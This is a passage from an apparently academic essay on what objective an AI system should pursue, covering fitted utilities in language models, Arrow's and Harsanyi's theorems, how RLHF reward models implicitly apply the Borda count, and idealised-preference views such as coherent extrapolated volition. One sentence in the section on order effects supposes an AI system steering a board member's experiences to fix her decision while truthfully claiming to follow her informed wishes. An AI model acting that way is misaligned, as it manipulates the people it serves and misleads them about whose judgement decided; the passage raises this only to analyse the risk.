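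They did so more accurately in larger models. Larger models' preferences were also firmer and less contradictory. In the largest, the probability of a cycle of the kind that drives a money pump was below 1 per cent. It would be 25 per cent if a model chose by tossing a coin, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of an election.

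Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. At a minimum, their results show that the models' answers have far more structure than a collection of unrelated opinions. These results don't contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*, because a model that prefers x to y 60 per cent of the time may have perfectly orderly averages and still answer inconsistently from one attempt to the next. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to the averages, while Hägele and colleagues counted the variation around them as error.

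The format of the questions made some of this order more likely. The models could not reply that they had no preference, so they could not express one of Thornley's gaps. A model that always picks the first option will choose x half the time when the experimenters swap the positions of x and y, which looks like indifference between them. To find a gap, the experimenters would have to slightly improve one of two closely matched outcomes and see whether the model's choices shift.

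Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the model's utilities for N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries and b is higher for Japan, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A difference of 0.23 gives a rate of about 10 if a is 0.1, but only about 1.26 if a is 1. A slight preference between countries therefore produces an extreme exchange rate when the model's utilities depend little on the number of lives. Both tendencies would be worth correcting, but a rate of ten to one does not by itself show that the model values some people ten times as much as others.

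The ranking this method recovers may also not be the model's own. The fitted utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is a major cause. A model that had learned to imitate a typical writer's answers might produce an equally consistent ranking. The researchers argue that so much structure goes beyond parroting, but consistency alone can't settle this, because the opinions in the training data may also be consistent.

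### Answers and actions

Researchers meet a similar difficulty when they use opinion surveys to find out which culture's values a language model shares. They assume that a model's cultural values are a property of the model and not of the test, that its views on a few issues predict its views on others, and that prompts can reliably make it take a particular culture's perspective. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested all three assumptions in *Randomness, Not Representation* and found that answers shift with the wording and format of the questions. They recommend that researchers try to break their own results and check whether they survive such changes.

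This is a reason for caution about *Utility Engineering* more than a refutation of it. Khan and colleagues studied cultural values, and Mazeika and colleagues varied the order of the options and checked how sensitive their method was to its settings. But swapping two options is a small change. A stronger test would present the same 500 outcomes as requests for advice, news stories or mid-task decisions, and see whether the utilities fitted to one format predict the choices in another.

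Even if a model's answers stayed the same in every format, they would be statements about preferences, which may not match behaviour. A person can say for years that she prefers exercise to television and still choose television. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance, since there were many options, but the utilities still don't explain many of the choices, and the answers had no consequences for the models.

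A more informative experiment would require a model to sacrifice something for the outcome it prefers. If the model ranks x above y, researchers could give it a task in which bringing about x takes more steps, or uses up a budget it needs for something else, and measure how much it gives up. They could then test whether its questionnaire answers predict the result better than its instructions do. This matters because an agent's answers may leave out much of what it does. The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied picked up useless keys on the way to its goal square, and a questionnaire about world events would be unlikely to reveal that habit.

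That model headed for the goal square because of the instructions in its prompt, and would presumably have gone somewhere else with a different prompt. A more capable model may follow a wider range of instructions more reliably. Its objective would then be clearer in each use, but it might have no single objective across all its uses.

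## Combining many people's preferences into one objective

An AI system that reliably does what its user asks has a fairly clear objective. When it works for a whole country or for humanity, people first have to decide what they are jointly asking for. In *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* (2026), Richard Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, gives the example of a request to grow the economy and solve inequality. Solving inequality could mean equalizing incomes or opportunities, and the request doesn't specify how much growth people would give up for either. Socher had earlier worked on an AI planner that designed taxes in a simulated economy to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. He points out that such a planner could have scored well while destroying the environment.

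The obvious solution is to ask everyone what they want and combine the answers. A procedure for combining them is called an aggregation rule, and social choice theory is the study of such rules. For now, we take people's preferences as they are and leave aside whether they would want something else if they were better informed.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose three voters rank three options as follows:

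- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Majority voting can produce inconsistent group preferences even when each voter is consistent. If voter 1 ranks three options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B, then a two-to-one majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow opened *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) with it, suggesting disarmament, cold war and hot war as the options.

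If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a machine that always followed the majority would be open to a money pump. It would pay to swap B for A, A for C and C for B, and end up with the option it started with. If the group instead votes on two options and then pits the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B.

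Each option is first for one voter, second for another and last for the third, so any rule that uses only the rankings and treats all voters equally and all options equally must result in a three-way tie.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form, which differs slightly from his list of 1950:

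- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers x to y, the group does too.
- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where anyone places a third option.

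If there are at least three options and more than one person, no rule meets all five conditions. An AI developer who wants to combine people's rankings therefore has to give up at least one condition.

Unrestricted domain is easy to give up when preferences follow a pattern. Suppose each worker in an office has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting produces no cycles, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The developer of a heating controller could rely on this result. A general-purpose system must also handle questions such as pension reform, where people care about several things at once and the options do not lie along one line. Christian List and colleagues published evidence in 2013 that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer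 to a single line, but a developer can't count on that happening.

Relaxing the requirement of a consistent ranking has limited benefit. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but indifference need not be, the only rules that meet the other conditions let some group of people decide whenever they all agree and give each member of that group a veto.

Giving up nondictatorship is reasonable for private matters. If an assistant drafts Alice's letters, her preferences alone can determine how they should sound. But letting one person decide on a pension system doesn't combine people's preferences about it. If a developer writes the objective without consulting anybody, the public cannot change the result by changing its mind. Arrow called this an imposed rule and ruled it out separately from dictatorship.

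Weak Pareto seems the hardest to abandon, since a rule that breaks it can choose an option when everybody prefers another.

That leaves independence, which many commonly used rules violate. Arrow defended it with an election in which one candidate dies after the polls close. Suppose voters give 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, 2 to their third and 1 to their last. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y dies and the ballots are recounted with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie with 7 each, even though every voter ranked y below x. Arrow thought it absurd for the result to depend on when y died.

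Critics reply that a third option can provide information. If a voter places many options between x and z, she may care a lot about which of the two wins. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, the economist David Pearce (2021) argues that Arrow should never have imposed independence on an ethical method of combining preferences, and blames the influence of logical positivism, whose adherents were suspicious of anything unobservable. The political scientist Iain McLean defends the condition on the practical ground that voters can easily manipulate rules that lack it.

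A developer who gives up independence can choose from many aggregation rules. But these rules often produce different winners from the same rankings, and the rankings don't show which rule to use.

### Adding up utilities

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Utility functions measured with gambles, like Alice's for pizza, include some of this information. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, used such functions to derive a formula for what a group should want. In the usual modern statement, his theorem assumes that:

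- each member's preferences between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions;
- the group's preferences meet them too;
- everyone agrees on the probabilities;
- if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility for an outcome x is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. If the group must also prefer any lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, every weight can be positive.

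A coin toss shows why the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob, a second is worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a third is worth 5 to each. A coin toss between the first two is worth 5 on average to each person, so both are indifferent between the toss and the third outcome, and the group must be too. The group values the toss at the average of its utilities for the first two outcomes, so its utility for the third must be halfway between them. Applying the same reasoning to every lottery rules out any other way of combining the utilities.

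The example also illustrates the main objection to the theorem, which is that a group that cares about equality may prefer the equal outcome to a toss that is certain to leave somebody with nothing. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that neither Alice nor Bob minds the toss, so it is unclear on whose behalf the group would object, though the loser may well object once the coin has landed.

Even if we accept the conditions, the theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose one option is worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 4 to Alice and 5 to Bob. With equal weights, the first option wins by 10 to 9. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so doubling all of Bob's numbers represents his preferences equally well. The second option is then worth 10 to Bob, and it wins by 14 to 10. Equal weights are therefore undefined until somebody chooses the units. In general, if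 one unit on Bob's original scale counts for w units on Alice's, the second option wins when 4 + 5w is greater than 10, which is when w is above 1.2.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Yet people compare how much different people would benefit whenever they give the last seat on a bus to the passenger who needs it most. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that questions about equality and the distribution of income require such comparisons. People have proposed several ways to make these comparisons exact.

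One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is to set everybody's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. With only the two options above, Alice's utilities become 1 and 0 and Bob's become 0 and 1, so the options tie. Adding a third option worth 0 to Alice and 5 to Bob breaks the tie, even though nobody would choose it over the second option, which is better for Alice and just as good for Bob. Alice's scale now runs from 0 to 10, so the second option is worth 0.4 to her, and its total beats the first option's by 1.4 to 1. The method also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is false if Bob is choosing between desserts and Alice between treatments for cancer.

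Ng draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the smallest improvement Alice can notice counts the same as the smallest Bob can notice, they have a common unit. This unit has the advantage of depending on psychology and not on which options are available. But suppose Alice can distinguish 100 steps between misery and bliss, and Bob only 20. Taking Bob from misery to bliss would then count for a fifth as much as doing the same for Alice, perhaps only because she notices finer differences. The unit also measures only happiness, and people want many other things.

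A third method is to imagine having each person's tastes and circumstances in turn, and to ask which life one would rather have. Harsanyi argued that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much factual information we have about the individuals. More facts about Bob's life help, but two judges who know all the same facts may still disagree about whether it would be worse to be a disappointed artist or a bored accountant, and they can't settle the disagreement by looking at Alice's or Bob's own preferences.

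The problem of units disappears if the group multiplies utilities instead of adding them. The options (10, 0) and (4, 5) then score 0 and 20, and doubling Bob's scale doubles both scores without changing the order. Multiplication also favours equality, since (2, 2) scores 4 and (3, 1) scores only 3, though both add up to 4. But the ranking depends on each person's zero point, which is as arbitrary as the unit. If we add 10 to all of Bob's utilities, the options become (10, 10) and (4, 15), and the first now scores higher, at 100 to 60. So the group has to agree on a baseline that counts as zero for everyone, such as what happens if they fail to reach a decision.

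Rough comparisons are often enough. If everybody accepts that a unit for Bob counts for at least twice as much as one for Alice, the second option wins even if nobody knows the exact weight. This works when one person's stake is obviously larger. But disputes about taxes or the speed of economic growth involve millions of people with stakes of similar size, so small changes in the weights can change the result.

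### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob, two farmers considering a canal, disagree about whether the coming decade will be dry or wet. If it is dry, Alice gains 8 from the canal and Bob loses 10. If it is wet, Bob gains 8 and Alice loses 10. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be dry, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be wet. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 6.2, so both want the canal.

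However, the gains and losses add up to −2 in either climate. A group that weights Alice and Bob equally will therefore reject the canal, whatever probability it gives to a dry decade, even though both of them want it. The group could approve the canal by giving Alice nearly all the weight and adopting her forecast, but its preferences would then be nearly the same as hers.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in the 1990s, proved that the problem is general. Roughly, if people differ enough in both their beliefs and their tastes, a group cannot have one set of probabilities and one utility function that respect every unanimous preference, unless it copies one of its members.

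It is reasonable to doubt that the group should respect unanimity here, because Alice and Bob want the canal for contradictory reasons and at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather. The group could settle the forecast first, perhaps by relying on whoever has predicted best in the past, and then combine only people's preferences among the possible results. Separating the two makes sense because forecasts, unlike tastes, can be checked. But it means overruling a choice that everyone involved would make, so the group is no longer taking people's preferences about policies as they are.

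### The rule hidden in preference training

Developers of language models routinely combine people's preferences, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

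The reward model usually assumes the logistic rule, with competence fixed at 1 and rewards in place of utilities. It has one reward function for everybody, so it treats disagreement between two people as random error about a ranking they share.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people really disagree, the fitted rewards rank answers by the Borda count. Under this method, each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it.

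Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last place. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although three of the five people prefer A to both B and C.

This happens because, if all pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equal its actual average. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C, an average of 60 per cent. B wins only 40 per cent against A but every comparison with C, an average of 70 per cent. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted average, B must get a higher reward than A. With A's reward set at 0, the best fit is about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer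 B to A, although 60 per cent actually prefer A to B.

Choosing B is arguably reasonable if the rule is meant to find broadly acceptable answers, since nobody ranks B last, while two people rank A last. But B wins only because C was a candidate. With only A and B, A wins by three to two.

This matters for language models because their training data often contain many versions of the same answer. If a paraphrase of C joins the list and everyone ranks it just below C, B's lead over A grows from 7–6 to 12–9. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy, proposed by Ariel Procaccia and others, that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. This keeps a near-copy from changing the rewards much, but someone must first decide how to measure closeness.

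Pooled comparisons also leave out how much each person gains or loses. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 20. Showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but four comparisons in five go against it. If the 20 per cent gained only 2, showing it would lower average utility by 0.4, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot in general identify the option with the highest average utility.

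They also give conditions under which the method works well. If the differences between people amount to random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the fitted rewards do rank answers by average utility. That condition may roughly hold when people judge whether a summary is clear, but it is unlikely to hold when they judge an answer about abortion.

People who know the rule can exploit it. If two of the three who prefer A pretend to like C better than B, B falls to 5 points and A wins with 6. Annotators who care about what the model learns therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

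Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of answers. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers then tested each model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. Training on both gave 25.1 per cent, a compromise that nobody had chosen. The researchers also trained a model to estimate a range of utilities for each answer, and penalised answers with a wide range. This lowered the figure to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The penalty is also a way of aggregating preferences, but one that the researchers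 chose deliberately.

### Choosing the rule openly

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine and use it. A developer who writes down principles for a model to follow, as in constitutional AI, still faces these decisions, because they have to turn many people's views into one document. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise argues that every training objective based on preferences contains a collective decision rule, so none is neutral.

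Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested common methods against two requirements. The first, unanimity, is that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward. The second is that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the method should produce that ranking.

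Their reward models are linear, which means that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as length and politeness. They proved that a broad family of fitting methods, including the one usually used in RLHF, fails both requirements. Breaking unanimity is surprising, because the Borda count respects it. The methods fail because the number of weights is limited, so changing a weight to fit one comparison also changes the reward of every other answer with that feature. If many comparisons pull the weights in one direction, the best overall fit may get a pair wrong even though everybody agrees about it.

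The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Real reward models are also more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer models. They don't expect perfect unanimity to be common in practice, but think any method should at least respect it. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that passes both tests in the linear setting. It is based on Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, but it considers only rankings that respect unanimity.

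Another approach deals with cycles by choosing at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the answers, chosen so that if we draw one answer from it and another from any other lottery, people prefer the first at least as often as the second. In Condorcet's cycle, it gives A, B and C a third each. With the five people above, it picks A every time, because A beats each rival by three to two. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback aims for such a lottery by having versions of a model compete to produce the preferred answer.

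Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Paul Gölz and others about how much average utility these methods can lose. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When η is large, the best answer is worth, in the worst case, at least η times as much on average as the one that standard preference learning picks. For a maximal lottery the worst-case ratio is about η/2, and no rule that sees one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee better. If η is 20, the best answer could therefore still be about ten times as good as the result, even under the best such rule. The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably because their choices then show which answer they prefer but hardly anything about how strongly. Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 also assumes that they can be compared between people.

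Asking each person for more than one comparison can recover some of the missing information. If each person makes a single comparison and the results are even, a developer cannot tell whether everybody is indifferent or half the population strongly opposes the other half. Under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to find out which preferences exist and how many people hold each. The developer can then pursue whichever group objective seems right, including one that favours equality. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published in August 2026, shows that in the linear setting, maximising a population's total welfare becomes a standard optimisation problem. It uses real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems to illustrate the effects of different training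 methods. Someone still has to choose the rule for combining preferences, but such work makes it easier to calculate what each rule would do.

Some developers avoid a single objective by training several reward models for different groups, or by adapting one to each user. This works well for poems and recipes, but it can't settle a pension reform, because the same reform applies to everyone in the country.

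### Letting a procedure decide

People often settle on a common aim without agreeing about what is best. The five people choosing between A, B and C might agree in advance to use the Borda count. B then wins, and the three who prefer A have lost under rules they accepted. Likewise, another voting system might have elected a different government, but most of the losers accept the result if everyone had an equal say, the rules were public and there will be another election. A legitimate procedure could presumably choose an AI system's objective in the same way, even though preferences alone do not determine one.

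This is a good answer to the claim that Arrow's theorem makes a common objective impossible, but it means the objective comes partly from the procedure. Suppose one AI system would bring about A and another would bring about B. If the five agreed to use the Borda count, the second system serves the group better, and if they agreed to hold majority contests, the first does. Until somebody names the procedure, "better for humanity" is incomplete in the same way as "more capable".

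A legitimate decision can still be wrong. A fair vote can produce a bad pension reform, and a minority that opposes the reform need not change its mind because it lost. People can use the procedure to decide what a system should be scored on, but they may still disagree about what it should pursue.

The procedure needs to be legitimate too, and people who know the options will judge procedures by their results. If the five choose a rule by majority vote, the three who prefer A will choose majority contests. The five might agree more easily before they know the options, but they would still need a way to reach agreement. In practice the regress stops when enough people accept a procedure, though people in another country or decade may not accept it.

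Legitimate procedures also produce much less than a utility function. A parliament decides on this year's budget and leaves most conceivable outcomes unranked. An AI system trained on a limited number of comparisons has to apply them to new answers, new questions and people who never took part, and nobody has voted on how it should do so. It could refer difficult cases back to the people it works for, much as a parliament meets again to handle new ones. An examiner could score it on how well it carried out each decision. That standard would be usable, but it would consist of partial instructions that later votes could reverse, not one fixed objective.

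### Who has to be counted

Every aggregation rule starts with a list of people. In the five-voter example above, leaving out two voters who prefer A makes B the winner under both the Borda count and majority voting. In RLHF, the list is often whoever the developer hired or whichever customers replied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled judgements of unrepresentative contractors does not reflect society's preferences.

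Counting everyone affected seems fairer, but it requires deciding what counts as being affected. Arrow compared a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land with his distaste for the existence of heathens in Central Africa. Most people would count the first preference and ignore the second, though Arrow expected some to do the opposite. The two preferences look alike formally, so he concluded that deciding which preferences are relevant is a value judgement.

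Some of those affected cannot vote. Small children and animals cannot compare policies, and it is uncertain whether any AI system has interests that should count. People not yet born cannot vote either, and a powerful system's decisions may influence how many of them there will be and what they will want. A procedure could appoint representatives for them, but somebody would have to decide how many votes the representatives get, and living people's preferences do not determine that number.

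## Whether better-informed preferences would agree

A vote on pension reform gives people who have misread the proposal the same say as everyone else. If most disagreements came from mistakes like this, they would shrink as people learned more and reasoned better. An AI system could then aim for what people would want with better information and reasoning, instead of what they want now. Philosophers first developed this idea as an account of what is good for an individual.

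### What a fully informed person would want

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Full-information accounts handle such cases by defining a person's good as, roughly, what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that part of the appeal is that the account ties a person's good to her own motives. Without some such tie, it is unclear why she should care about her good.

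The informed version of a person usually acts as an adviser to the actual person, because the two may need different things. Someone who knows every language has no use for a dictionary but may still want her ignorant self to buy one. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asks what the adviser would want the actual person to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that the adviser can't reasonably want her to have a desire she has no rational way of acquiring. So what the adviser can recommend depends on what it could reliably explain to her.

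Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. As Murphy (1999) reports, one of his reasons was that the limitations these accounts remove help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, made a related argument, which Norlin (1995) summarised in a review. Its steps are roughly these:

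1. A person's good is what an adviser would choose for her after fully appreciating every life open to her.
2. Fully appreciating a life takes a certain kind of character.
3. Some of the lives open to her call for incompatible characters. One might be a life of sympathetic attention to others, and another a life of resolute insensitivity.
4. An adviser flexible enough to appreciate both would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

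If all four are true, there is no adviser's verdict to settle such choices. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is easier because neither choice changes the chooser's tastes.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. A defender might suggest that the adviser live each life in turn and compare them from memory, but she would then judge the earlier lives with the character the last one gave her, so the result could depend on which came last.

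In her other argument, Rosati grants that the adviser exists but asks why anyone should listen to her. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much a blunt person hurts her friends. If the blunt person has none, the adviser's wishes may matter as little to her as a chocolate lover's order matters to someone who hates chocolate. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivational system. This helps if the blunt person wishes she were kinder, but not if she is content as she is. Norlin suggests a more modest adviser, who knows only as much as the person herself is capable of knowing. Such an adviser would be easier to recognise as the same person but would correct fewer of her mistakes.

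### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a superintelligence should start by predicting what people would want under better conditions, and act where those wishes agree. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and working it out means extrapolating from the actual Fred in several ways:

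- Knowing more: Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- Thinking faster: with an extra week to think, someone who planned to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way.
- Being more the people we wish we were: Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The extrapolated Fred would be horrified by the plan.
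- Having grown up further together: the prediction includes how people would influence one another, since nobody forms opinions alone in a padded cell.

People's wishes also determine how the procedure works. It leaves out any desire that Fred would not want it to count, and it can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become less reliable. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree, at medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

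People's extrapolated wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Comparing the strength of different people's wishes requires a common unit, which Harsanyi's theorem does not supply. The system should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

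Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this before he finished the essay. He came to think that strict rules about agreement might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, and that the design should include them only if it would still be easy enough to replace. The main purpose of the first design was to determine what should come after it.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version, in which the system does what most existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control.

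Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect people's better-informed wishes to agree more than their current ones do. Some disputes rest on factual errors that knowledge would remove, and others on poor solutions that people would improve with more thought. He adds that wishes born of love for everyone add up, while those of people who hate each other cancel out. The point about facts is convincing. Alice and Bob, who wanted the same canal because of contradictory forecasts, would at least learn which of them was wrong. The point about love is weaker, because two people who wish everyone well can still disagree about whom to help first.

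Extrapolation could also make people's preferences diverge. The forum post *CEV* argues that coherence becomes harder the further we extrapolate. A reader who commented on the post would rather find humanity's shared wishes first and then extrapolate those. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and in that case he would let the system try one other order of evaluation before giving up. If both orders gave coherent but different answers, the system would use the answer from the order the programmers had put first.

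### The same facts in a different order

Suppose a hospital's new wing can treat either 10 patients a year with a severe illness or 1,000 with a mild one. Ines, a board member, has the deciding vote. Let k be the number of mild cases that matter as much to her as one severe case. She should choose the severe patients if k is above 100 and the mild ones if it is below. Her k starts at exactly 100, so she decides to spend a week on the ward with the severe patients and a week in the clinic with the mild ones.

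The first place she visits, whichever it is, changes k by a factor of four. The second changes it by a factor of only two, because by then she has a view of what matters and uses it to interpret what she sees.

| Order | k after the first week | k after the second week | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, then clinic | 400 | 200 | Severe patients |
| Clinic, then ward | 25 | 50 | Mild patients |

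Both orders are reasonable, and Ines meets the same patients and learns the same facts in each. She need not make a factual or logical mistake in either, yet each version of her can explain where she thinks the other went wrong. If she began on the ward, she may conclude that no number of itchy rashes is as bad as one person being unable to breathe. If she began in the clinic, she may be glad that she gained a sense of proportion before the ward could overwhelm her.

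An order effect of this kind would be an error in a forecast, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same numbers and so gives the same probability whatever order the evidence arrives in. No corresponding rule determines how much a week on a ward should change k.

Averaging the two results doesn't help much. The average of 200 and 50 is 125, which favours the severe patients. But we could equally well measure what fraction of a severe case one mild case is worth. The two results are then 1/200 and 1/50. Their average is 1/80, so k is 80, which favours the mild patients.

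Whoever arranges the visits can therefore decide the vote, just as a chairman can decide the outcome in Condorcet's cycle by setting the order of votes. If the clinic were easier for an AI system to run, the system could send Ines there first and then truthfully report that it was following her informed wishes.

The numbers are invented, and real people may be less sensitive to order. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises the possibility that order would still matter even if a person eventually learned every fact, read every novel and had every experience. Much of ordinary life seems to work this way. Someone who meets a partner who loves the Stoics may start reading Seneca and end up with interests and friends they would not have had if they had met someone else.

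### Choosing a procedure takes values

Ines's case is part of a larger problem that Carlsmith describes for the view that what is valuable, for a given person, is whatever an idealised version of her would value. Suppose different ways of idealising her lead to different values. Something must then determine which way counts, and there are three candidates:

1. The facts about the world, apart from anyone's attitudes. These do not tell her how to resolve conflicts between the things she cares about.
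2. Her present attitudes. These may conflict over procedures as much as over everything else.
3. Her idealised attitudes. To know what these are, we must already have chosen a way of idealising her.

If none of the three determines a procedure, somebody has to choose one, and that choice depends on values of the kind the procedure was meant to supply.

The argument does not apply to a machine whose goal is stored in a known part of its program. We could give a paperclip maximiser more knowledge without changing the stored goal, and know that its goal was still to make paperclips. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such part. He suspects that idealisation seems simpler than it is because people think of cases like someone drinking petrol believing it is gin, where the goal is clear and only the drinker's factual belief is wrong.

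Full information is the most plausible neutral procedure, but it is less neutral than it sounds. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, would turn her into an egoist. If her idealised self has read it, she is an egoist who believes the book enlightened her. To exclude the book as brainwashing, we would need a standard for telling persuasion from manipulation. He also notes that a mind with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. If such a version of himself wanted to build something he couldn't comprehend instead of a world of happy puppies, he could not tell whether it had discovered something precious or gone wrong.

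Even when her present attitudes are consistent, appealing to them would also mean that she couldn't be wrong about the procedure. Yet people do reject a method of reflection when they see that it would make them give up something they cherish. Using her idealised attitudes is circular, like choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring only that the idealised person approve of the process that produced her is too weak, because successful brainwashing could meet that condition.

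This argument depends on different procedures giving different results. If all sensible procedures led to the same values, it wouldn't matter which one was used. Carlsmith allows that they might do so, but nobody can run these procedures on a person to find out.

### Living with more than one answer

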